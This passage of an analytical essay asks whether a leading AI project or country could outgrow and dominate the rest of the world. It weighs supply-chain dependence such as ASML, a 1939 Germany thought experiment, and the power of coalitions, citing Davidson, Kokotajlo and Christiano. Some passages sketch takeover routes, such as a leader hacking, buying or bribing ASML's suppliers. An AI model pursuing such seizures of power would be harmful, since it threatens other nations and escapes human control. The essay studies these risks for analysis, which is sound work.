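Supply chains are another obstacle. Davidson points out that without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to print advanced chips. He still thinks a country that already produced more than half of world output could cut itself off from trade. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so the leader's share stays the same. That result depends on equal losses, and a leader that relies on a few foreign machines for all its computing power might lose much more than its rivals. It could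 reduce the damage by separating gradually, and Davidson notes that if its economy doubled every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be a minor drawback.

### A 1939 army without its trade

The earlier dispute over whether the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910 is an instance of the same problem. The reader who raised it argued that strategic advantage is "fully contextual". Germany's army depended on the suppliers of its time. Tsarist Russia, for example, could not have sold it what the Soviet Union did. The tanks and their crews would have been just as good in 1910, but a lack of fuel would have limited what the army could do.

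The reader, drawing on the military historian Martin van Creveld, added that this kind of dependence is fairly recent. Earlier European armies lived off the land and used captured equipment. Cortés's men, for example, could eat Mexican maize. By the First World War, guns and railways differed so much between countries that an army often couldn't use what it captured. Tanks also need fuel, which an army can't take from local fields as it can food.

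This weakens the conquistadors as a precedent for AI, which needs chips and a lot of electricity. But surroundings can also make a modest capability decisive. Another reader imagined an AI that is good only at choosing targets in a nuclear war. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a country with a large arsenal could use it. For that country, a mediocre AI might complete a set of capabilities it had spent 70 years assembling.

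The thought experiment puts Germany at a disadvantage that a leading AI project would not face, because it moves Germany to another decade. But the project's rivals could stop trading with it, which would have some of the same effects.

### Coalitions

Rivals can also combine their strengths. Suppose Birch and Cedar share everything and use whichever of them is better at each task. They now score 10 in hacking and 6 in everything else:

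| Rule | Alder | Birch and Cedar together |
|---|---|---|
| Total strength | 39 | 40 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 6 |
| Strongest single capability | 8 | 10 |

The coalition beats Alder under all three rules, although Alder had the highest total before the other two joined forces. Pooling helps their weakest capability most, because each partner makes up for the other's weakness. It doesn't improve their strongest capability, which is still Cedar's hacking.

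Kokotajlo doubted in 2019 that coalitions would stop a leading AI project. He argued that AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, so sharing it is harder than organising a trade embargo. In the comments he added that a large coalition would leak. The leader could use the leaks while keeping its own work secret, unless the coalition put a few people in charge of everything. He observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one if they united, but they rarely unite. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength.

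Christiano saw no reason for a coalition to look so different from the ordinary world economy. Companies already combine their strengths by buying from one another, without a central committee or a shared laboratory. A leader can buy from them too, but only while investors will fund a project that sells nothing in return.

They also disagreed about whether AI progress depends more on talented people or on computing power, energy and data. Christiano's emphasis on the latter looks stronger in 2026, when leading developers are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computers and AI does a growing share of the research. Partners can pool computers more easily than the ideas researchers exchange in conversation. But secret know-how still matters, and partners may not want to share it with a potential rival.

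History gives some support to both views. Kokotajlo estimated that in 1941 the Axis powers were about 300 Elo points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would give them roughly a 15% chance of winning. A coalition did form against them, but only after they had conquered much of Europe. If a coalition takes two years to organise, it will be too late to stop a project that needs six months.

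A coalition can act sooner if it already controls something the leader needs. The Dutch and American governments have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China for years without having to share secrets. Davidson suggested that ASML might similarly refuse a leading AI company's terms and wait six months to work with that company's rival. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides, and that few other companies would be as hard to replace. China's long struggle to obtain precision optics suggests that money and espionage work slowly when suppliers' governments are determined to block them, though China did not have superhuman AI to help.

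The leader can also seek partners. If Alder teams up with Birch first, their total is 43 and their weakest link is 6, so Birch may prefer Alder's offer to Cedar's. The Belfer Center finds that partnerships with Europe, Japan and South Korea make the United States significantly more powerful, especially in quantum technology, semiconductors and biotechnology. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, which makes them a more plausible candidate to outgrow the rest of the world than the United States alone.

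Kokotajlo also replied that a successful coalition is just another project, so if it succeeded, one project would still have a decisive advantage. This is true by definition, but twenty governments in a coalition would probably find it harder to agree on ruling the world than one company's management would.

Its members would also have reason to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners can do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first bloc, since they are unlikely to be in every later majority. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or AI might help its members make promises they couldn't break. A single country has less of this problem because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking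 away.
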